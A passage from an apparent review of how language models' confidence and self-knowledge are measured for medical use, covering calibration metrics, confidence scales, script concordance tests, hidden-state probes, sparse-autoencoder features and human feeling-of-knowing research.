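These ratios can be unstable. Three months before the correction, Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on the same 3,000 general-knowledge questions. One was uncompressed, and the other was compressed by storing each number less precisely. Of four subjects, arts and literature had the lowest M-ratio in the compressed model (0.61) and the highest in the uncompressed one (1.54). The subjects ranked in the same order by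 AUROC in both versions.

All the d′ values in that study were below 1, so dividing by them magnified small changes. The study also used the method that Cacioli later rejected, so it isn't a fair test of the M-ratio on two-way questions. Its results are a good reason to distrust M-ratios that other researchers have calculated the same way.

Exam questions with four or five options don't meet the two-way requirement either. A researcher could keep only the right option and one wrong one, and Liu and colleagues describe a study that converted multiple-choice questions into two-way ones before calculating a similar ratio. But removing options makes the questions easier and raises the success rate of blind guessing on a four-option question from 25% to 50%. It also removes much of the uncertainty a doctor has before narrowing down the possibilities.

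### Measuring information instead

Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure that works for any number of possible answers. It calculates how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right, as a share of the uncertainty there was to begin with:

information score = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy of correctness. If a is the model's accuracy, it equals

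H(correct) = −a × log₂ a − (1 − a) × log₂(1 − a)

For a model that gets 80 of 100 answers right, this entropy is 0.72 bits. The numerator, called mutual information, is this entropy minus the average entropy that remains once the confidence is known.

Suppose the model gives high confidence to 50 answers, of which 48 are right, and low confidence to the other 50, of which 32 are right. Knowing the confidence reduces the entropy from 0.72 bits to an average of 0.59, so the score is 0.13 / 0.72 = 0.18. A score of 0 means that confidence gives no information about correctness, and 1 means that it identifies every error. Even at 0.18, a low-confidence answer is nine times as likely to be wrong as a high-confidence one.

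In a small sample, even random confidence scores will seem informative by chance. Cacioli estimated this effect by shuffling the scores 2,000 times, and subtracted it. The measure also ignores direction, so a model that was always less confident when right could do well. A separate check showed that the models' accuracy rose with their confidence.

The four models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on one set of general-knowledge questions. All four scored lowest on science and technology, which may be a bad sign for medical questions, though the study didn't test those separately.

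In an earlier version, the ranking by information score was the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy, largely because of the faulty marking. With corrected marks, Mistral's information score fell from 0.33 to 0.21, and the correlation between accuracy and information score weakened from −1.00 to −0.80. On a second set of questions, the correlation was zero. With only four models, a correlation of 0.80 or stronger in either direction would occur by chance a third of the time.

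The corrected program still rejected some right answers. People reviewed a sample of the answers it had rejected and found that 18.4% were right. The information score is a sound replacement for the M-ratio on open questions, but it ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC on both sets of questions. AUROC would have led to the same conclusions here and is easier to explain to a doctor.

### Confidence scales and round numbers

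Psychologists know that the number of points on a rating scale affects how people use it. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions.

Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95, which it gave on 42% of questions, and it was right on 85% of those. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers.

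A confidence threshold may therefore give a hospital less control than it expects over how many questions go to a doctor. If a model mostly reports 90, 95 or 100, raising the threshold from 91 to 94 will change almost nothing, while raising it from 95 to 96 could send nearly half of all questions to a doctor.

Dai and Wang then raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, but the models' ratings stayed near the top and did not spread over the new range. They also tried a scale from 3 to 38. Every model still favoured multiples of five, and Qwen3-30B gave a number clearly outside the range in 21% of its replies.

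They recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which gave the highest M-ratio for all six models and for a seventh added as a check. Compared with the usual scale, it raised the M-ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. But these ratios treat right and wrong answers as the two conditions, so Cacioli's objection applies to them.

They also depend on a fixed cutoff between high and low ratings. When nearly half of a model's ratings are exactly 95, the result can change a great deal depending on whether 95 counts as high or low. A hospital could try both scales on its own questions and compare them by AUROC, which needs no cutoff.

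### Script concordance tests

A script concordance test measures how a new fact changes someone's opinion. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, recommend it for ambiguous situations that ordinary exams test poorly. A question might describe the man with painful urination, suggest chlamydia as the cause, and then add that an ordinary urine culture grew nothing. The test-taker judges how this result affects the likelihood of chlamydia.

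The answers range from −2 (the new fact almost rules out the diagnosis) through 0 (no change) to +2 (the diagnosis is now almost certain). Since experts can reasonably disagree, there is no single right answer. The most common answer among a panel of experts earns full credit, and less common ones earn less (Custers, 2018, *The script concordance test*).

Suppose six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. If credit is proportional to the number of experts who chose each answer, +1 earns 1 point, +2 earns 0.5, 0 earns 0.17 and the negative answers earn nothing.

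McCoy and colleagues gave these tests to language models in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. An early version, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 questions from ten sets, nine of which had never been released. The researchers compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists).

The PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes final results for ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The best models matched or outperformed students on several tests, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

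Models tuned for reasoning chose −2 and +2 too often, and often failed to recognize that a new fact should make no difference. The summary suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible. That can't be the whole explanation, because o3 is a reasoning model and had the highest score.

The scoring makes it hard to tell poor judgement from an unusual use of the scale. In the example, a model that chose +2 would lose half a point even though it agreed with nine of the ten experts that chlamydia had become more likely. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* found that human test-takers could inflate their scores by answering 0 to every question. Conversely, a model that avoids 0 could lose marks.

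Researchers could reduce this problem by scoring direction and size separately. They could first check whether the model and the panel agree on whether a diagnosis has become more likely, less likely or neither, and then check whether the model overreacts. They could also ask for a probability before and after the new fact.

Even with these changes, the test would not show whether a model can detect its own errors, because it does not require the model to state its confidence in an answer. A low score also does not mean that a model is bad at diagnosis in general. o1-preview scored only 58.2%, but *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) reports on a study in which the model outperformed physicians on some other clinical reasoning tasks.

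The models in the *NEJM AI* study are also old by late-2026 standards. A later study from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham tested 21 models on cases that revealed information in stages. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest overall score, 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest, 64%. Newer models generally did better, but they were still weak at listing the possible diagnoses when they had little information.

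### Easy and hard questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for this effect in a preregistered study. Across several sets of questions, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy.

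Difficulty is usually awkward to measure because a question that is hard for people may be easy for a model. The researchers therefore built LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they could calculate. Each question gives a person's sex and current age and asks the model to guess the person's age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess will be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

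US life tables supply the true probability. For a guess g and a margin of r years, it is

p = Σᵢ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from g − r to g + r

Here Sᵢ is the probability that the person survives to age i, and qᵢ is the probability that someone who reaches that age dies before the next birthday. These probabilities let researchers score every guess without waiting to find out when anyone dies.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the margin, but by less than their chance of being right.

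| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidence given as a multiple of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The reasoning models were much better calibrated than the chat models, although their guesses were hardly more accurate. But some of the chat models were smaller or older, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Claude Haiku 3, the worst calibrated, gave about the same confidence however hard the question was.

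To explain the hard-easy effect in people, Michael and colleagues favour the idea that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder. This is simpler than other possible explanations, such as vanity or wishful thinking, and it fits models as well as people.

The effect was larger among the 118 internists who diagnosed two easier and two harder cases. Their accuracy was about 50 percentage points lower on the harder cases, but their confidence was only 8 points lower. On LifeEval, the models' chance of being right fell by 82 points between the widest and narrowest margins, and their confidence fell by 46. This doesn't show that models are better than doctors at recognizing a hard question, because LifeEval questions include the margin, which indicates how hard they are, whereas a rare disease can look like a common one.

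GPT-4.1-nano's medical results look more like the internists'. Its confidence averaged 78% on Nazzal's two-way diagnosis task, where it was right 94% of the time, and 80% on MetaMedQA, where it was right 56% of the time. The two studies used different prompts, but its confidence seems to have barely responded to the large difference in difficulty.

### Familiar questions, repeated trials and changed prompts

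Models may have seen the test questions in training. If a model has memorized the answer to a MedQA question, its high confidence in that answer will be justified and will improve its calibration score. But this gives no evidence about how well calibrated the model is when a new patient describes similar symptoms. The script concordance study is less affected by this problem because most of its questions had not been public.

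The life tables behind LifeEval may also have been in the models' training data. Michael and colleagues argue that this should have raised both accuracy and confidence, so it doesn't undermine their comparison of the two. It could still make the models look better calibrated than they would be on an unfamiliar forecasting task.

The main problem with testing individual doctors is that each one diagnoses too few cases. Language models avoid this problem because they can answer thousands of questions. With 10,000 questions, researchers can measure one model's calibration precisely, and they can start a new conversation each time so that fatigue and learning from earlier questions don't affect the answers. But results from one model reveal little about other models, while a study of 100 doctors gives some idea of how much doctors differ.

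The result also applies only to the prompt and model version tested. GPT-4o recognized about 4% of the unanswerable questions in MetaMedQA without a warning and about half with one. Not every prompt change matters so much. When Dai and Wang told GPT-5.2 to act as a well-calibrated forecaster, its results hardly changed. Doctors also respond to how an examiner words a question, but a hospital can change a model's instructions or install a compressed version of it overnight, and would need to repeat the tests each time.

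## Reading whether a model knows from its internal activity

Besides reading a language model's answers, researchers can examine its hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. If these differ between questions the model will get right and questions it will get wrong, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. A hospital can usually do this only with a model it runs itself, because suppliers of commercial chatbots don't release hidden states.

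### How to build a probe

Building a probe takes five steps:

1. Ask the model a large set of questions with known answers.
2. Mark each of its answers right or wrong.
3. Record the hidden state of the last token of each question, before the model writes its first word.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict from this hidden state whether the answer was right.
5. Test the classifier on new questions.

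The classifier multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, write it as

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.3. The total would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and the probe would give the model a 69% chance of answering correctly. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so a probe can fit its training questions by chance, which is why the test on new questions matters.

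Training usually chooses the weights that minimize the average of −log(p) for questions the model got right and −log(1 − p) for those it got wrong. A simpler method needs no such fitting. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, averaged the hidden states for right answers, averaged those for wrong answers, and subtracted one from the other:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

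score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A positive score means the hidden state lies on the "right answer" side of the midpoint. Like semantic entropy, the score isn't a probability.

### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the two measures that most later work builds on. One of them, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "A" when it is shown a question with its own proposed answer and asked whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. Measuring P(True) requires no trained probe.

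P(IK), short for "the probability that I know", is an estimate, made before the model answers a question, of the share of its attempts that would be correct.

Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to stay near 50%. Adding twenty examples helped. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped with short answers, but less with code and mathematics. Seeing these answers in effect gives the model some of the information that answer agreement uses.

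To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and trained both together. The table gives AUROCs for their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
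|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Discrimination carried over from trivia to some other tasks, but calibration often did not. On story completion, the trivia-trained version had a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by reporting 50% every time.

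P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, rose when the researchers gave the model a source containing the answer, so it did not depend on the question alone. They acknowledged that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer itself. When they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, each predicted its own success only somewhat better than the other's.

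Because Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model, their results don't show how much of the signal existed beforehand. Later researchers have mostly left the model unchanged. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) used no training. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, read the probability of "Yes" at many layers and tokens, and took a weighted average. With a 3.8-billion-parameter model, this gave an AUROC of 0.647 on trivia, no better than the 0.649 from the last layer and last token alone. Trained probes have done considerably better on trivia, though on other models.

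### From trivia to more specialized facts

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on general trivia would work on narrower subjects. They asked six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which country a city is in, when a notable person was born and which country won a particular Olympic event. The questions had no answer options, so lucky guesses were rare.

The probe's AUROC beat the best alternative by 0.10 to 0.22 on birth years, 0.05 to 0.18 on cities and 0.04 to 0.15 on medals. The alternatives were the model's stated confidence and classifiers that saw only the question's text. One of these classifiers did slightly better than the probe on the trivia itself. Just 160 trivia questions were enough to train a usable probe, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540.

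The signal was weak in the early layers, grew until about the middle of the model, and then levelled off. The best layer was usually between the middle and the end. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know" without being asked to, more often on questions with low probe scores.

The trivia-trained probe also worked on simple sums, but did little better than chance on multi-step word problems. This could matter in medicine, because many MedQA cases require reasoning as well as recall. The study included no medical questions, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a trivia-trained probe would lose on such cases.

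An and colleagues used a probe to teach models when to abstain. The usual method trains a model to say "I don't know" to every question it has answered wrongly, but some right answers are lucky guesses and some wrong ones are slips. In the hidden states, known and unknown questions overlapped in what the researchers call a "gray zone". They measured each question's distance from the probe's dividing line,

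d = |w · h + b| / ‖w‖

and trained only on the most distant quarter.

The score, out of 100, measures both how well a model answers questions it knows and how well it declines ones it doesn't. Llama 3 8B scored 77.1 on trivia, compared with 74.4 with the usual method. On SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, it scored 30.7 instead of 25.4. Qwen3-8B gained 2.6 points on trivia but only 0.7 on SimpleQA. Reading the hidden state after the answer instead of before it made little difference.

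### Mapping the boundary fact by fact

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest of these studies, covering 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. Five open models answered questions about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight in English. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, weak if between 25% and 75% were, and unknown otherwise. Depending on the model and language, between 67% and 93% of facts were unknown.

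The researchers trained probes on three of the models:

| Model | AUROC | Depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 16 of 32 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.923 | 33 of 48 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.890 | 39 of 60 |

These scores are high partly because the test was easy. It compared known facts with facts the model got wrong all eight times, leaving out those in between, which the model got right only some of the time. A doctor would probably want a warning about those too, since a model that names the right drug in half its attempts is unsafe to rely on.

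A single answer was also enough to identify most unknown facts. When that answer was wrong, the fact was unknown 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 71% to 88% across all facts. Telling known facts from weak ones took at least four answers. However, this method needs an answer key to check whether an answer is wrong. A developer could use it to find gaps in a model's knowledge, but it can't warn a doctor about a new question. The probe can, because it needs the answer key only during training.

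The high share of unknown facts also makes warnings look more reliable than they would be on a medical exam. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the unknown facts and wrongly flags 10% of the known ones. If 85% of facts are unknown, 98% of its warnings are right, but that falls to 32% if only 5% are unknown, as on an exam that is easy for the model. At the lower rate, a hospital would have to check about two correct answers for every wrong one it caught.

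Aijaz and colleagues also found that different models lacked many of the same facts. Of the facts one model lacked, 76% to 99% were also missing from another. A probe could therefore do fairly well by recognizing obscure subjects, without detecting anything specific to the model. Page views, used as a measure of popularity, were a poor predictor of which facts a model lacked, with an AUROC of at most 0.60, but they are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text.

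### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A successful probe shows that hidden states contain information about whether the model will be right. To find out whether the model uses this information, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe how the model's behavior changes.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders to detect whether a model knows something from the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number measures the strength of one feature, and many features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a tone.

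The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For instance, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The features that best separated known from unknown names across categories were in the middle layers.

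They then steered the model by adding a feature's direction to its hidden states:

h_new = h + α × d

where d is the direction and α is the strength. Gemma 2 2B normally refused some of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it refuse nearly all of them, and even made it decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model also made refusals much rarer.

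These experiments show that the features affect whether the model refuses, which a probe alone can't establish. The changes were large, however, about twice the normal size of the hidden state. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-name feature may lead to refusals partly by reducing attention to the name in later layers, where the model would otherwise retrieve facts about it.

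In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A "can't answer" pathway is active by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar names switch it off. The model may invent an answer when a name is familiar enough to switch off the pathway but the model hasn't learned the fact. A similar failure could happen in medicine, where a drug's name may appear thousands of times in the training data without the model learning the right dose for a patient with kidney failure.

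A model that recognizes a name often doesn't know a particular fact about it. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, found that for 1,865 of 3,669 names, Gemma 2 2B could recall some facts but not others. They therefore trained probes to predict whether the model would recall individual facts correctly, such as who directed a particular film. The probes achieved an AUROC of about 0.90 on new questions for both Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

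That figure also comes from an easy comparison. A fact counted as known if most words of the answer were among the model's 500 most likely tokens, and as forgotten if most were in the least likely 30% of its vocabulary. A word ranked 400th would almost never appear in an answer, so many "known" facts could still have led to errors. Some of the probe's success may also come from names the model knew everything or nothing about.

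### Adding knowledge without updating self-judgement

Developers often train a finished model further on new material. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's judgement of what it can answer still matches what it can answer after this training. Psychologists use "feeling of knowing" for a person's sense that they could produce an answer they haven't yet recalled. The researchers measured a version of this in models by asking "Can you answer this question correctly?" and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

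To locate the signal, the researchers corrupted the name in a question, which disrupted the judgement, and then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time. Restoring layers about two-thirds of the way through the model best recovered the judgement. Earlier research had found that models retrieve facts sooner, about a third of the way through. Training on facts mainly changed the early and middle layers, while training on judgements mainly changed the late ones.

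In the main comparison, the researchers trained seven models on new facts and then on judging whether they could answer. The table shows five of the models:

| Model | Gain in accuracy from the facts | AUROC before | AUROC after the facts | AUROC after judgement training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12 points | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 points | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 points | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
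| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 points | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 points | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

All seven models became more accurate after learning the facts, but AUROC fell in six of them. Most of the falls were small, and some could be noise, but the 3B model's judgement became almost useless. Further training on judgements raised every model's AUROC above its starting point while keeping most of the gain in accuracy.

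In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, training on 5,000 trivia questions raised accuracy on those questions from 68% to 87% but lowered it on new ones from 67% to 55%. The model then classified almost every question as one it could answer, and its AUROC on new questions fell from 0.688 to 0.519. The researchers' method, which trains knowledge and judgement separately, gave 69% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.809 on new questions.

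Fine-tuning on medical text could cause the same problem. A model might learn a lot of cardiology but still judge its knowledge by what it knew before, or it might become overconfident in specialties that the new text didn't cover. This is an inference from work on trivia questions, and the harm isn't inevitable. In the earlier comparison on Spanish residency questions, MedGemma's confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as the general model Gemma's did.

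Developers should retest self-judgement and rebuild any probe after every round of medical training. In Fu and colleagues' experiment with three successive updates, the AUROC of a judgement component trained only after the first update fell from 0.798 to 0.754. Retraining the component after each update kept its AUROC near 0.80.

### Correct answers and endorsed answers

A probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones may instead learn something that usually accompanies correctness, such as whether the model endorses its answer. Lu (2026) tested this possibility in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*.

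Suppose the correct answer to a question is chlamydia. A model gives that answer but, when asked, rates it as probably wrong. On another attempt it answers syphilis and rates that as right. A probe that detects correctness should score chlamydia higher, while one that detects the model's endorsement of its answer should score syphilis higher. Ordinary test sets can't easily distinguish the two kinds of probe, because models endorse most of their right answers and reject many of their wrong ones.

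A probe can have a high AUROC for correctness even if it detects only whether the model endorses an answer. If a model endorses 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, such a probe will have an AUROC of 0.80. Yet it will misclassify every right answer the model doesn't endorse and every wrong answer it does, including the confident errors that a doctor most needs to catch.

Lu asked four open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, questions about mathematics and film actors. Each model gave eight answers per question. Lu kept one right and one wrong answer to each question, asked the model whether each was correct, and used only pairs where the model was at least 70% confident in both judgements. Lu took the hidden states from the end of each answer, before the model saw the request to judge it.

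Probes built from the average difference between right and wrong answers mostly tracked endorsement rather than correctness. Lu trained them on one subject and tested them on the other. Across eight tests on the four models, the probes ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones in 57% to 87% of pairs.

Lu then used the mix of cases to estimate separate directions for endorsement and correctness. On the conflicting cases, AUROCs across subjects were 0.57 to 0.93 for the endorsement direction and 0.17 to 0.44, worse than chance, for the correctness direction. The same pattern appeared on general exam questions and questions about common misconceptions.

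This seriously weakens the argument that a probe must detect truth because it works on several subjects, since a model's tendency to endorse its answers can carry over between subjects just as well. The study doesn't show how often conflicts occur in ordinary use, because Lu selected questions that produced them. It also doesn't test probes that read the question before the model answers, so it counts more directly against probes that check finished answers.

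### Tests on medical questions

Evidence on medical questions is much scarcer than on trivia, and it comes mostly from small open models. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) reports the most informative test. It paired each of 500 MedQA questions once with its right answer and once with a wrong option. Four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters read each pair, followed by "Is this answer medically correct?", and a linear probe had to use the model's internal activity to tell right answers from wrong ones.

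On new MedQA questions in textbook style, AUROC ranged from 0.733 for Gemma-2-2B to 0.802 for Llama-3-8B. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

| Change from the training questions | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | 0.03 |
| The same questions in patients' language, clinical shorthand or slang | 0.10 |
| Medical questions from a general exam collection, MMLU | 0.12 |
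| MedMCQA questions | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, the probes had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.60. Rewriting 100 of its short questions as MedQA-style cases made no difference. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how exam writers construct wrong options, but they inferred this by ruling out other explanations and didn't test it directly. A hospital couldn't assume that a probe trained on one exam would work on another, let alone on its own patients' questions. On 84 real questions from an online forum, AUROC was about 0.69 for the two larger models but 0.54 and 0.61 for the smaller ones.

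The probe's scores were also badly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.341. Platt scaling reduced this to 0.135.

P(True), which needs no training, did as well as the probe on Llama-3-8B and nearly as well on Qwen2.5-7B. This would make sense if the probe mainly detects the "Yes" or "No" the model is about to give. If so, Lu's objection applies here too, although Mishra and colleagues didn't test for it.

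The researchers also supplied the answers in their experiment, and models can recognize some answers that they can't produce unaided. The results therefore provide little evidence about P(IK), or whether a probe can predict a wrong answer to a medical question before the model gives it.

Other medical studies fill only part of this gap. *KA2L* (2026) trained probes to detect a model's uncertainty and reported similar trends on MedMCQA and trivia, where the best AUROC was 0.91. Mishra and colleagues cite Berkowitz and colleagues, who trained a probe for prediction and calibration together and cut ECE on MedMCQA by up to 96%. In *MedProb* (2026), classifiers trained on hidden states averaged about 81% accuracy on three sets of questions about medical images. *Reverse Probing* (2026) used internal activity to find unsupported statements in clinical summaries, which is a different task from predicting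 whether a model can answer a question.

A probe also has to improve on the confidence signals that a hospital can get more easily. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested this by adding hidden states to a detector that already used signals from the models' output. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, the gains were 0.004 or less, because the output signals and the identifiers themselves already provided almost all the useful information. Even a modest gain may be worthwhile if the hospital runs its own model, since reading a hidden state takes far less computation than generating ten answers. But some of the information a probe detects may be available from the question alone. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states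 predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than simple features of the prompt.

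## How question wording can be mistaken for knowledge

When a probe reads a model's hidden state before the model answers, the model has processed only the question. The question's wording alone often predicts whether the model will be right, so the probe can succeed without detecting what the model knows.

Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about common infections but only 30 of 100 about rare inherited kidney disorders. A classifier based only on words such as "urethritis" and "nephropathy" could give every infection question a high score and every kidney question a low one. Its AUROC would be 0.81, which could be mistaken for the result of a good probe, but it would do no better than chance within either topic. A probe trained on the same 200 questions could reach 0.81 in the same way, because hidden states also encode the topic.

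For a given model, the prompt essentially determines the hidden state, so a signal read from that state may reflect the question's wording rather than the model's knowledge. The two can be told apart only when one changes and the other doesn't. If the model learns a fact and the question stays the same, the signal should rise if it tracks knowledge but not if it tracks wording.

Few studies run that test directly. More often, researchers train a surface baseline, a classifier that has only the question's text, and report how much better the probe does:

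margin = probe's score − best surface baseline's score

The simplest surface baseline counts words. It works like a linear probe, but with word counts in place of the numbers in a hidden state. Many versions first adjust the counts so that rare words matter more:

adjusted count of w = (times w occurs in the question) × log(N / n_w)

Here N is the number of questions and n_w is the number that contain the word w. "The" gets almost no weight because nearly every question contains it, while "nephropathy" gets a large weight. Researchers call this weighting TF-IDF.

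### The feeling of knowing in people

Psychologists faced a similar problem in explaining people's feeling of knowing. An early theory held that people check their memory directly. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this to looking up a file's name in a computer's directory without opening the file.

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, tested whether the feeling of knowing depends on the answer. They trained people on unfamiliar arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27. *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) describes the method. Each time a problem appeared, participants had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. They then had 1.4 seconds to start answering if they chose to retrieve, or 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. Correct, fast retrieval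 earned much more than calculation.

People who chose to retrieve an answer usually could. But some problems were tricks that reused familiar numbers with a different operation, such as 25 × 39 for someone who had practised 25 + 39. Participants were as likely to think they knew the answers to these problems as to the originals. How often they had seen the parts of a problem predicted their feeling of knowing better than whether they knew the answer did.

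The students may have mistaken the trick problem for the original and briefly recalled the original's answer. To test this, Schunn and colleagues showed 25 students some problems many times but rarely let them answer. On five of every seven showings, the screen went blank as soon as the student had chosen to retrieve or calculate. Students still chose to retrieve based on how familiar the problem was, even though they had had little practice with its answer. In a second experiment, the effect persisted when students had become familiar with the problems a day earlier.

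Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found a similar split between feeling of knowing and recall using pairs of words. Rating the first word for pleasantness beforehand raised people's feeling of knowing the second word without improving their recall of it. Generating the second word instead of reading it improved recall but didn't raise the feeling of knowing. But in a later experiment with general-knowledge questions, prior exposure to either the question or the answer raised the feeling of knowing.

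In Koriat's rival account, people start searching their memory and judge whether they know the answer by how much comes to mind and how easily, whether or not it is correct. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, describe an experiment in which people studied nonsense strings of letters. Their feeling of knowing rose with the number of letters they recalled, including wrong ones. That number predicted later recognition of the string about as well as the feeling of knowing did (correlations of 0.58 and 0.55).

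On this account, the feeling of knowing is usually accurate because most of what comes to mind is correct. It fails when a question brings wrong answers to mind. When Israeli participants were asked which US state Yale University is in, none gave the right answer and 42% gave a wrong one. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognizing the right one at 45%, but only 8% recognized it. The same question about the College of William and Mary, a less familiar name, produced no answers and little feeling of knowing.

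Koriat and Levy-Sadot combined the two accounts. They proposed that a familiar question first prompts people to search their memory, and what they find then further raises or lowers their feeling of knowing the answer. To test this, they wrote 18 sets of four questions. One set covered the composer and choreographer of *Swan Lake* and of *The Legend of Joseph*, a less familiar ballet. People can think of more composers than choreographers, so the composer questions offered more possible answers.

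Forty students estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, where guessing gives 25%. Their estimates averaged 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. Yet the questions were about equally hard, since an earlier group had correctly answered about 8% of the familiar ones and 7% of the unfamiliar ones. A larger supply of possible answers also raised the estimates, but mainly when the subject was familiar.

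Psychologists still use both ideas. The review *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* lists partial recall, familiarity with the question and a combination of the two as the main explanations. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016) note in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions* that earlier results conflict on how much the accuracy of partial memories matters.

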